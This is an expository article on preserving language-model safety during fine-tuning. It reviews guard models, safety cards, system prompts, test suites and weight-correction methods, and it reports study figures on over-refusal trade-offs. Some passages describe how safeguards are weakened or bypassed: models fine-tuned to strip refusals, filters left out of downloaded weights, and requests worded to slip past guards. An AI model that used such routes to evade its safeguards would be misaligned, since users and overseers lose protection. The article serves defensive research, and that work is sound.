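If Maya publishes her model, whoever downloads it will know less about it than she does. Chae and colleagues tried to solve this problem in a position paper at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. They examined the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. When the cards discussed safety at all, they often relied on general disclaimers, such as a note that the model may generate harmful content, without saying what anyone had tested or how the model had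 failed.

The researchers also describe a "hidden heritage problem". Developers often train one model on another's outputs, and the new model can acquire the earlier model's refusal behaviour along with its knowledge. If the new model's card doesn't mention the earlier model, later developers cannot tell where the safe behaviour came from or how far to trust it.

The proposed safety card is a form the model's maker fills in. Its first sections record the base model, any merging, other models whose outputs went into the training data, and each stage of safety training. The maker then reports how the model responded to five kinds of harmful request: direct, paraphrased, framed as fiction, built up over several turns, and designed to bypass safeguards. The maker also enters the number of test requests and who or what judged the answers.

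It also has tick boxes for particular fields. The medical ones cover whether the model avoids diagnosis without a disclaimer, avoids instructions on treatment or prescriptions, refers people to professionals, and corrects false medical claims. These are more definite than anything on Google's page. But Maya's chatbot would fail the one on treatment and prescriptions if it told patients how to take the tablets their doctor had prescribed, so she would still have to explain her own policy.

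In a separate section for people who make derived models, Chae and colleagues state that the safety results apply only to the release that the maker tested. They say anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update or replace the card, and should test safety again even if the change seems minor, or at least "spot-check key safety scenarios". Developers should also mark which parts of the inherited card are still valid. This would put the warning on the page where Maya downloads the model, and she is much more likely to see it there than in a provider's separate guide.

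That advantage lasts only as long as the card stays with the model, and the researchers acknowledge that documentation tends to get lost as people copy and modify files. They suggest that hosts could eventually carry the information forward automatically. Another weakness is that the form asks for the most effective known way to bypass the model's safeguards and how much effort it takes. An honest answer would help careful developers, but it would also save time for anyone trying to remove the safeguards.

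Legal scholars have also raised a more general doubt about disclosure, arguing that nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform the people who receive them. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards have a more sophisticated audience. This is only half convincing, because someone who can fine-tune a model can certainly run a safety test, but the case for guidance rests on the assumption that many such people do not know they need one. A form with dozens of boxes could easily hide the instruction they most need, and Chae and colleagues caution against asking for too much. They leave the question of whether safety cards would reduce misuse to future experiments.

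### Can guidance be specific enough?

The usual complaint about guides is that they leave questions like Maya's unanswered. She knows that she should add safety examples and test again, but not how many examples to add, what to test or when to stop. Meta is similarly general about how to balance safety and usefulness. It gives the example of a user who asks how a Ponzi scheme works, says that a model that blocks more bad requests will also block more good ones, and leaves developers to decide on the balance.

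The best current reply is Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026). Scale AI, which sells training data and model testing, chose four risks from the NVIDIA and Microsoft list in December and applied the guidance to NVIDIA's open Nemotron models. For each risk, its staff measured the model's behaviour, retrained the model where necessary, and measured again. To catch over-refusal, they paired requests the model should refuse with similar ones it should answer.

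One of the risks was profiling, in which a model sorts people by traits it has guessed, such as religion or national origin. Scale AI wrote 260 profiling requests and paired each with a lawful version of the same task that left out the profiling. For example, it is lawful to rank job candidates by interview score, but not to also flag those who are probably foreign-born. On the first try, the model declined 8% of the profiling requests before retraining and 59% afterwards. The retrained model still completed 99.8% of the lawful versions. It declined 54% of the profiling requests in tenant screening and law enforcement, which were absent from the training data.

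Scale AI tested how a model handled dangerous requests, such as planning an attack, using a benchmark of 500 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones that resemble them. The results quantify the trade-off that Meta describes only in words. When the model reasoned before answering, fine-tuning on examples cut its risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without making it refuse more harmless requests. Further training cut the score to 15.3 but raised the share of harmless requests it refused from 8.0% to 12.5%. With both sets of figures, a developer could decide whether the further drop in risk score justified the additional refusals.

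Guidance can lead to a precise procedure, at least when experts apply it. Scale AI's staff had a red team to write their training data and a benchmark the company had built. The retraining against profiling took 27 hours of processor time and cost about $186, not counting the work of writing the requests and checking the answers. Scale AI's staff were also retraining the models to make them safer, whereas Maya wants to teach Gemma a new task without making it less safe.

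She could still borrow the method of pairing requests. One question might ask how many tablets of a painkiller would kill someone, and the other how many an adult can safely take in a day. She could write a few hundred such pairs with a doctor and test the model on them before and after fine-tuning to see whether it had become more dangerous or only less helpful. Neither Google's page nor the safety card provides those questions, and a general guide probably couldn't, because the right answers depend on what the clinics want their chatbot to do.

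## The case for ready-made filters and tests

Writing a few hundred test questions with a doctor is a lot of work for a two-person company like Maya's. People who favour ready-made tools think safe practice should take developers almost no effort, so providers should ship filters and tests that work as soon as they are installed. When the French company Mistral released its free filter Shieldstral in 2026, ROOST's president, Camille François, said that every company that opens its safety tools "makes safe deployment easier for the next team, whatever their size". Ponak adds in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that no organisation should have to choose between running no safety model and paying for one it cannot inspect.

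Ready-made filters, prompts and tests do not change the model's weights. A filter that runs as a separate program keeps working however much fine-tuning has weakened the model. In telecom tests by Djuhera and colleagues, a Llama model's harmful-response rate rose from 11.3% to 27.0%. A filter that stopped 85% of harmful requests would reduce the 27.0% to about 4%. That assumes the filter and the model fail on different requests, which is optimistic because an obscurely worded request could get past both.

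### How a guard model works

Most of these filters are guard models. Shieldstral is a good example because it turns every decision into a yes-or-no question.

1. The developer writes a policy. For Shieldstral, this consists of a short description of the setting and how strict to be, followed by a question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?"
2. The developer's software sends the guard a user's request, the assistant's answer, or both.
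3. The guard returns a score between 0 and 1. Shieldstral's score is the probability it gives to "yes".
4. The software compares the score with a threshold the developer has chosen. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.
5. If the score is above the threshold, the software acts. It might block the message, replace the answer with a refusal or pass the conversation to a person.

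Maya could ask the guard whether an answer tells a patient to change a prescribed dose, and send any answer that scores above 0.5 to a nurse. To also limit advice on combining medicines, she would add a second question, and the guard would run once for each.

Ponak points out that whether a service checks every message or only a sample often depends on cost. Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and runs on a single consumer graphics card. Mistral also uses it to screen its own fine-tuning data. Other developers could do the same, though a guard model would probably miss examples that look harmless but weaken safety.

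### Fixed categories and written policies

According to the comparison of guard models in *TRACE* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma each come with a fixed list of harms and don't accept custom categories. Developers don't have to write a policy, which fits the aim of asking almost no effort of them, but they have to accept Meta's or Google's definition of harm.

Guard models differ a good deal in what they count as unsafe. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares the verdicts of several guards on the same sentences. Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had an agreement score of only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Llama Guard's fourteen categories derive from Meta's usage policy and give a lot of weight to privacy and intellectual property. Among sentences that ordinary data filters had let through, 22.8% of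 Qwen3Guard's "unsafe" verdicts were for politically sensitive topics. A news site that installed Qwen3Guard without checking its categories could block its own political coverage.

*CoPE* (2025) notes that older classifiers of this kind must be retrained to apply a new policy. Newer guards read the policy along with the text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reasons through the policy in writing before it gives a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it for subtle harms, for developers with too few examples to train a classifier, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed. Musubi's PolicyLM also reads a written policy, but it returns a score for each category in one pass without writing anything, which makes it fast enough for live chat. According to Ponak and colleagues, models that write out an answer are too slow for live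 chat because each check takes seconds.

Most of the open safety models released in 2026 take a written policy as input. This gives developers more control but leaves them with some of the work that ready-made tools are supposed to remove. In ROOST's own tests, Shieldstral did better with detailed policies than with terse ones. ROOST collects well-written policies for others to copy, and it worked with OpenAI on the company's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which explains how to write a policy.

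### How accurate the guards are

In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared guards on 7,533 English requests and responses, some deliberately borderline. They set each threshold so that the guard flagged no more than 5% of the safe items, then counted the harmful ones it caught.

| Guard | Policy | Harmful requests caught | Harmful responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Fixed | 45.2% | 65.6% |
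| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | Written | 40.4% | 65.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | Written, with reasoning | 66.1% | 35.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | Written, with reasoning | 62.3% | 31.0% |
| Iris Content Guard | Fixed | 78.6% | 93.2% |

The researchers work for Reflection, the company that makes Iris. Reflection also built the test and trained Iris on the policy used in it, so Iris's lead is weak evidence of how it would do under someone else's policy. The other models' scores are more informative, although Qwen3Guard was at a disadvantage because it cannot take Reflection's policy as input.

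The reasoning guards did badly on responses partly because their scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes the threshold hard to adjust. Without any adjustment, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B flagged 10.1% of safe responses. Reducing that rate to below 5% also meant discarding many correct verdicts. With false alarms limited to 10%, it caught 67.4% of harmful responses. A developer who needs few false alarms may therefore be better off with a guard trained to produce graded scores.

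Guards look better than this on public benchmarks. After Ovalle and colleagues removed items whose labels conflicted with their policy, many models had F1 scores above 95% on several public sets. F1 combines the share of harmful items a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The researchers concluded that these sets are becoming too easy to be useful for comparing good guards.

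Real posts are harder to moderate. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky and found Llama Guard ineffective without further adaptation. General-purpose models given Bluesky's written policy reached an F1 of 0.60 on random posts, nearly three times the score of the site's existing system. Images are also difficult. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) changes the policy from one test to the next, and Llama Guard 4 was right 51.4% of the time, little better than guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 67.8% of the time.

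Ponak warns that a guard can score well on a standard test because its built-in judgement happens to match the policy, and then fail when a developer's rules differ. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest policies contain about 16 independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions. In one example, a chatbot must say that its guidance is not legal advice unless the user faces a deadline, in which case it must tell the user to stop compiling personal data until a lawyer has cleared it. The hardest policies express similar rules in invented terms, so a model cannot rely on what it already knows about safety.

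The models had to name every rule that a conversation broke, usually five or more. These are the shares of conversations in which they got the whole set right:

| Policy | GPT-5.5, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| Invented terms | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

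This test is stricter than the one a simple filter needs to pass, since a filter can block a conversation after finding one broken rule. Still, the drop from 38.6% to 2.0% should concern anyone who plans to paste in a long company policy. Asking about one rule at a time prevents most of that drop, but the researchers had already placed the relevant exceptions beside each rule. A developer would have to do the same and pay for a separate check on every rule.

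Guards are also less reliable outside English. Qwen3Guard's makers report that it covers 119 languages, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that multilingual guards rely heavily on machine translations of English safety data. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), people labelled models' replies to 50 harmful prompts in each of four languages. Qwen's guard matched their labels on all 50 replies in Korean but only 35 in Swahili, and a guard based on Google's Gemma matched 44 in Korean and 32 in Swahili. The samples are small, and mistranslation may explain some of the gap because the labellers read Korean translations.

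*UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for ten African languages, similarly found that every family of models scored highest in English, where gpt-oss-safeguard-20B reached an F1 of 97.3. The researchers call such results a "deceptive ceiling". Maya would need to test a guard separately in each language her patients use.

### What a 2% false-alarm rate means

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 0.5% are harmful. Its filter catches 85% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It therefore catches 4,250 of the 5,000 harmful requests and misses 750. It also wrongly flags 19,900 of the 995,000 harmless ones.

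So the filter raises 24,150 flags, and fewer than one in five is correct. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, r the share of those that the filter catches and f the share of harmless requests it flags, then

share of flags that are correct = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

With these numbers, 17.6% of the requests the filter flags are harmful. Catching every harmful request would raise that share only to 20.1%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 29.9%. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1, so a small change in the false-alarm rate has a large effect.

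The example assumes a filter that works better than some real ones. If the service used gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, and the guard performed as it did in Reflection's test with a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would catch about 3,300 harmful requests and raise 49,750 false alarms. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer borderline requests than that test, so the guard might do better in practice. Ovalle and colleagues advise developers to find out by labeling a sample of their own conversations, and to use that sample to choose the threshold.

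The effect of false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. If the software blocks every flagged request, it refuses 19,900 people with harmless questions. Ponak and colleagues recall that in 1996 residents of Scunthorpe, an English town, could not sign up for the internet service AOL because its profanity filter blocked four letters in the town's name. If a person instead spends 30 seconds reviewing each flag, the work takes about 200 hours.

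A larger guard could check the 24,150 flags first. If it confirmed 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the false ones, 3,825 harmful requests and 1,990 harmless ones would remain, so about two flags in three would be correct. It would also wrongly clear 425 harmful requests that the first guard had caught. In practice, the second guard would probably do worse, because two guards tend to make mistakes on the same cases. *SafeRoute* describes another way to save money, in which a small program predicts which inputs are hard and sends only those to the large guard.

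### Protective system prompts

A warning in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, is an even easier protection to add. The developer only has to paste in a paragraph, but the effect varies from model to model.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, October 2026) tested the safety prompt written for Llama 2 on four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model had a tool for fetching web pages and received 296 harmful requests, each with a link to a page that would help fulfil it. A request counted as accepted if the model called the tool.

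On average, the warning lowered acceptance from 67.7% to 62.1%. Acceptance fell for three models, with the largest drop for Llama-3.2-3B, from 65.9% to 47.0%. But Qwen-2.5-3B accepted about 45 more requests with the warning, raising its rate from 67.2% to 82.4%, and chance is unlikely to explain a change that large. The study does not explain the increase.

A warning in the tool's description not to use the tool for harmful content worked better. All four models then accepted fewer requests, 59.8% on average. With both warnings, the average was 55.8%, but Qwen-2.5-3B accepted 70.9% of requests, more than it did with neither warning.

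These figures overstate the danger somewhat. A model that fetches a page may still refuse to use it, and 80 of the 296 requests were for copyrighted text. Models accepted those requests far more readily than requests about weapons or crime. Comparing the prompts is still useful because every model received the same requests under each prompt.

Translating the instructions can also weaken them. In a separate test, Nawal and colleagues sent four closed models requests in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili. Translating the system prompt and tool description from English into the user's language raised acceptance by 5.8 to 12.1 percentage points. A developer translating a product for a new market could easily make this change without thinking of it as a safety decision.

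### Test suites

Developers can discover that a warning has backfired only by testing the model with and without it. A safety test suite makes this fairly easy by supplying a file of prompts and usually a program that sends them to the model, has another model judge the replies and reports the scores. Before release, a developer can run the suite on the original and adapted models with the same settings and compare the results, allowing for random variation between training runs.

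HarmBench, one of the most widely used test suites, has no harmless requests, so it cannot measure over-refusal. XSTest includes safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. FORTRESS, which Scale AI used when it retrained Nemotron, also includes harmless prompts that resemble its dangerous ones about national security and public safety. NVIDIA and Microsoft published tests along with their October guidance, so companies can now measure many of the risks it lists without writing their own questions.

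A test suite is informative only if the developer runs the model the way users will. Scale AI's retrained version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 15.3 for risk on FORTRESS when it reasoned before answering and 38.1 when it did not. A company that tested with reasoning on, then switched it off to save money, would release a much riskier model than its tests showed.

Language can make as large a difference. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts in English but 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5-7B refused unsafe prompts about as often in every language, but its over-refusal rate was 6.4% in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. A single combined safety score would not distinguish between these two problems.

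A reply that the judge marks as harmless may not be a refusal. When Nawal and colleagues required their four small models to answer in Chinese or Hindi, an automated check classed only 40.0% of 200 harmless replies as real refusals. Another 51.5% gave the language as the reason for not answering or were useless as answers. Those replies were harmless because the model's language skills were weak, so a developer who replaced it with a more fluent model could lose that protection.

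Someone therefore has to read a sample of the replies. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which describes a joint testing exercise, concludes that automatic judges are a promising start but still need human oversight, especially when the harm is subtle.

### Leaving the filter out

The main objection to filters is that whoever runs an open model can leave them out. The provider of a closed model runs the filter on its own servers, where customers cannot disable it. Llama Guard is a separate download from Llama, so someone who wants instructions for a weapon can run Llama without it. Scale AI gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency who uses an open model on a network with no outside connection. The provider cannot filter the analyst's requests, so the model itself has to recognise dangerous ones.

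Supporters can reply that this matters little when the developer wants the filter, because its purpose is then to restrain the product's users. The maker of a school app, for example, runs both the model and the filter on a server that the pupils do not control. The pupils can try to word a request so that it gets past the filter, but they cannot uninstall it.

The reply is weaker when the weights leave the developer's server. If Maya publishes her adapted model, anyone who downloads it gets the weakened refusals without the guard that made up for them. If an app runs entirely on a patient's phone, the patient has access to both the model and the guard. A busy developer who wants a filter may also not install one, although providers could include a guard in the software that runs the model and switch it on by default.

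## Methods that preserve safety during and after fine-tuning

A guard model has no effect when someone downloads the weights without it. Researchers have therefore tried to make the model itself keep refusing harmful requests, either by changing how developers fine-tune it or by repairing it afterwards. This work matters most to people who want safety built into developers' tools, because training software could apply many of these methods without developers having to learn anything.

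### Screening the data

A developer can start by leaving out the examples most likely to weaken refusals. Screening methods give each example z a risk score and keep the example only if

risk(z) < cut-off

These methods differ in how they score training examples. Wang and colleagues compared the training step each example would cause with a dangerous direction and a safe one. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) describes two other methods. SAFT identifies harmful examples by the pattern they produce in the model's internal values. SEAL learns to rank the examples through two linked optimisations, which takes much more computation.

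Screening whole examples has a blind spot. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, found that guard models can miss harmful text inside otherwise useful examples. They propose deciding token by token how much the model should learn. Their method compares the probabilities that two reference models give to each token in an example answer. One model has intact safety training (probability p) and the other has lost it (probability q). With the settings they recommend, each token's share of a normal training step is roughly

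share = min(1, 2p / (p + q))

If the safe and unsafe models give a token the same probability, the developer's model learns from it as usual. If the safe model gives it a probability of 0.01 and the unsafe model 0.30, the token's weight in training falls to about 6% of the usual amount. The method preserved refusals in An and colleagues' own tests, but the developer needs an unsafe reference model and must compute two extra sets of predictions for every example.

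### Mixing in safety examples

Screening can remove harmful lessons, but it doesn't give the model any reason to keep refusing. A developer can supply one by adding harmful requests paired with refusals, so that training minimises the error on both:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ L_safety(θ)

L_task is the model's average error on the developer's examples, L_safety is its average error on the refusals, and λ sets how much the refusals count. Most developers would set λ only indirectly, through the number of safety examples they add. If they add 600 to a file of 20,000 others and train as usual, λ is 600/20,000, or 0.03.

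Mixing safety examples into fine-tuning data goes back to *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). The researchers added 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca examples and used LoRA to train base LLaMA and Falcon models on the mix. They read 50 replies to malicious instructions from a model trained without safety examples, and 44 were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made the replies much less harmful, with no clear loss on general tests. But with 2,000, the model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as where to shoot a photo.

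The wording of the safety examples mattered too. Models that had learned to refuse harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, were more likely to comply when the same request was phrased as an instruction to write a guide. Bianchi and colleagues showed that a few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse, but they started from models without safety training, so they did not test whether such examples can preserve existing refusals.

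Djuhera and colleagues added Bianchi's examples to their telecom data. For the largest dataset they used 2,500, about one for every 190 telecom training examples. With these examples, the harmful-response rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning was 10.1% instead of 27.0%, slightly below the 11.3% it had started with, and its accuracy on telecom questions stayed at 47.6%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat the rate was 8.5% instead of 36.7%, still above the original 5.0%. Refusals written specifically for telecom brought no notable further improvement. The researchers did not report over-refusal, so the models may also have become more reluctant to answer harmless questions outside telecom.

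Pham and colleagues tested whether some safety examples work better than others. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus safety examples from Bianchi's collection, chosen either at random or by picking clear refusals spread evenly over the categories of harm. With 150 safety examples, the model answered 27.4% of a set of harmful requests after random selection and 20.4% after careful selection. With 500, the rates were 8.7% and 7.8%. Careful selection is therefore most useful to a developer with very few examples. Using 250 random examples gave a rate of 14.4%, which was better than using 150 carefully selected ones.

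Maya can use these studies to decide how many safety examples to include, a number missing from Google's page. Three per cent of her 5,000 exchanges would be 150 examples, a reasonable place to start. She would still have to check that the chatbot answers ordinary questions about doses.

### Replaying the original model's predictions

A written refusal shows the model one acceptable answer. The original model holds more information than that, because at each point in a reply it gives a score to every token it could produce next. Dark Experience Replay, or DER, records those scores for a set of harmful requests and penalises the new model for moving away from them:

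L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ × average of ‖f_θ(x) − z‖²

Here z stands for the original model's scores and f_θ(x) for the new model's scores on the same text. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so storing the scores for 250 replies of 100 tokens each would take about 1.6 gigabytes at two bytes per score.

DER comes from continual learning, the study of how to teach a neural network new tasks without losing old ones. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared six such methods in December 2025. Learning without Forgetting needs no safety examples. It runs the developer's own prompts through both models and penalises differences between their internal values, h:

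L(θ) = L_task(θ) + β × average of ‖h_θ(x) − h_safe(x)‖²

Elastic Weight Consolidation instead penalises changes to individual weights. It adds the sum of (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)², where Fᵢ estimates how much the safe behaviour depends on weight i. A fourth method, A-GEM, compares the direction g of each training step with the direction s that would improve the refusals. If the two conflict, meaning that g · s is negative, it removes the conflicting part and uses

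g − (g · s / ‖s‖²) s

Alssum and colleagues gave the base version of Llama-2-7B their own safety training, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 5,000 examples of school mathematics. In a second test, one in ten of the fine-tuning examples was harmful. They also tried mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data and using Safe LoRA, which corrects the LoRA update after training. The over-refusal rates in the table come from the second test.

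| Method | Harmful-response rate, harmless data | Harmful-response rate, a tenth harmful | Maths score, harmless data | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 24.8% | 1.3% |
| Mixed-in safety examples | – | 5.8% | – | – |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 22.0% | 14.4% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 2.7% | 20.4% | 3.0% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 16.6% | 22.6% | – |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 44.8% | – | 23.8% | – |
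| Safe LoRA | – | 24.4% | – | – |

DER preserved safety best as the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data rose. When 30% of the examples were harmful, its harmful-response rate was 4.8%, compared with 59.9% for Learning without Forgetting. The comparison does not include the model's over-refusal rate before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether DER made the model more cautious or only kept it as cautious as it had been.

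Mixing safety examples into the training data provides much of DER's benefit without stored scores or new training code, reaching 5.8%. The two methods were almost level on film review classification, at 6.4% for mixing and 5.9% for DER. DER had a clearer advantage on programming data, at 1.7% compared with 7.2%.

Alssum and colleagues' starting model also exaggerates the problem. Its safety training had only 10,000 examples, half of them harmless requests, and it lost its refusals far more easily than Meta's own chat version of Llama 2. After Qi and colleagues trained that version on school mathematics, its harmful-response rate was only 3.3%. A developer who starts from a provider's chat model and trains on mathematics may have much less safety to restore.

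### Keeping the safety prompt for use

The easiest method is to fine-tune a model without a safety prompt and add one when running it. A safety prompt is a standing instruction, such as Meta's, to be helpful but safe. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) recommend this method in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They found that it is a mistake to include the safety prompt in the training examples as well, as a developer who plans to use one would naturally do. The method requires no changes to the data or the training software.

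Researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics three times with Meta's safety prompt and three times without it. They then sent each version 400 direct harmful requests.

| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in use | Harmful-response rate | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Yes | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| No | No | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| No | Yes | 1.1% | 30.0% |

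Leaving the safety prompt out of training and adding it in use cut the rate from 18.1% to 1.1% but lowered the mathematics score by 3.5 points. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning making a model most compliant with prompts in the format it saw during training. A model that sees the safety prompt in every training example learns to comply when the prompt is present, while a prompt added only in use keeps most of its original effect.

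Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 requests that combined harmful content with a maths problem. The original model declined almost all of them, but a model fine-tuned on mathematics answered many, even when its training data included safety examples, which did not cover requests of that kind. Leaving the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and adding it only when the model was used substantially reduced the harmful answers.

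A safety prompt protects a model only while the prompt is in place, so it suits developers who run the model on a server but does little for those who publish the weights. Developers should also test the prompt on their chosen model, because Llama 2's safety prompt backfired on one small Qwen model in tests by Nawal and colleagues.

### Correcting the weights after training

Safe LoRA works on a finished LoRA add-on and needs no further training. It relies on the provider having published both a pretrained and a chat version of the model. For each weight matrix that the developer adapted, the method first calculates what the provider's chat and safety training changed:

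V = W_chat − W_pretrained

It then builds a projection from V and applies it to the developer's own change, ΔW:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

CΔW emphasises the parts of the developer's change, ΔW, that lie along directions the provider's training also used. If the cosine between ΔW and CΔW is below a threshold, the method replaces ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, it leaves the layer unchanged. The weakness is that V contains everything the provider taught at that stage, including how to hold a conversation, so a layer can diverge from V without becoming dangerous.

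In telecom tests by Djuhera and colleagues, Safe LoRA reduced the harmful-response rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 27.0% to 12.7%, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 46.7%. It did much worse in tests by Alssum and colleagues, where the training data was partly harmful, leaving harmful-response rates between 24.4% and 72.4%, depending on the task. Safe LoRA is therefore not a reliable safeguard for developers who aren't sure their data is clean.

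Merging is a related approach. The simplest version averages the fine-tuned model with the original:

θ_merged = αθ_tuned + (1 − α)θ_original

For a LoRA add-on, this means multiplying BA by α, so a smaller α removes some of the damage but also some of the new skill. MagMax, the merging method that Alssum and colleagues tested, keeps the larger of the changes that safety training and later fine-tuning made to each weight. It lowered the harmful-response rate after programming training from 46.4% to 9.3%, but the share of programming problems the model solved fell from 20.7% to 14.6%.

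Djuhera and colleagues' own method, SafeMERGE, uses Safe LoRA's cosine similarity measure to find suspect layers, then merges only those layers with the matching ones from a copy of the model trained on 1,000 safety examples. With SafeMERGE, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a harmful-response rate of 8.7% and an accuracy of 47.3%. The method also reduced the share of harmful requests that the published Gemma telecom model answered in one test from 88.5% to 9.3%. The researchers tried many thresholds and merging weights and reported the combination that best balanced safety and accuracy, so a developer who picks settings in advance will probably get somewhat worse results.

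A third way to correct the weights is to calculate a safety change once and add it to any derived model in the same family. RESTA does this by subtracting an unsafe copy of the original model from the original. The difference, δ, is a set of numbers as large as the model itself:

θ_repaired = θ_tuned + γδ

### A patch for other people's models

Most of these experiments used models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. A company that downloads somebody else's derived model often doesn't know how it was trained. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, studied this harder case.

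The study began with a January 2026 census of 2,688 fine-tuned models and LoRA add-ons on Hugging Face, derived from four popular small models with 1 to 2 billion parameters each. A keyword search narrowed these to 1,298, and a language model then read their model cards. It judged that 1,067 documented the task, 362 the training data, and only 147 (5.5% of the whole collection) any safety intent or measures. These 147 can include models intended to remove refusals, because the study counts a statement of that aim as a safety note.

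For the main audit, the researchers chose eight models from the Llama-3.2-1B family and four from the Qwen3-1.7B family. They favoured models with informative model cards and deliberately included models with different purposes, so the averages describe this selection and not Hugging Face as a whole. Fifteen public test suites measured refusal of harmful requests, refusal to help with cyberattacks, over-refusal, and general ability. The safety score is 100 minus the average harmful-response rate.

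The original Llama model scored 55.8 for safety and the eight others averaged 50.9, a loss of 4.9 points. One of the eight is the pretrained version of Llama, which never had the instruct training and so had no safety training to lose. Without it, the mean loss is about 3.1 points. Two more probably started from the pretrained version, because in the layer where Han and Takahashi compared weights, both differ from the instruct model by 18.3%, the same as the pretrained model. The other five lost only 0.9 points on average.

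One of those five models lost only 1.9 points, even though its maker had tried to remove its refusals. Either the removal barely worked or the tests could hardly detect it. All the models ran with the same system prompt telling them to refuse unsafe requests, which may have hidden some of the damage.

The Qwen models' mean safety score was 0.7 points higher than the original model's, but their rate of refusing harmless requests rose from 53.6% to 73.7%.

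The patch itself is simple. Han and Takahashi ran the original model on about 6,000 harmful and harmless prompts and recorded its internal values just before it began each reply. In each layer they subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, v, along which the original model separates the two kinds of request. For each of the two matrices W in a layer that write its results, the patch adds

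ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

The term vᵀW measures how strongly the layer's output points along v. On the original model, the patch therefore multiplies that part of the output by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. For the small models, λ was 0.2, which makes the signal 20% stronger. Strengthening this signal fits the finding by Cao and colleagues that fine-tuned models can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but act on the difference less reliably.

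Calculating the patch took one to two minutes on a single graphics processor. The patch is a rank-1 LoRA adapter, so a company can attach it to any model in the family and remove it later. Han and Takahashi tested it on the two small families and on four models derived from each of two larger families. All figures are averages in percentage points.

| Family | Safety lost in fine-tuning | Safety gained from the patch | Rise in over-refusal from the patch |
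|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.9 | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.3 | 5.6 | 7.6 |

Fine-tuning lowered the safety scores of the small Llama models by 4.9 points, and the patch then raised them by 8.5, so the models ended up safer than the originals. The patch also raised the safety scores of the small original models, so it is better understood as a general push towards refusing than as a repair of what fine-tuning broke. That may be welcome in a model that refuses too little, but the larger models had serious side effects. In the 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, safety rose by 5.6 points, while over-refusal rose by 7.6 points and general ability fell by 2.5.

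The over-refusal may be partly avoidable. The patch had increased over-refusal in two models, but reduced it when Han and Takahashi took the harmless prompts from Alpaca instead of from their own test suites. They tried this on only those two models.

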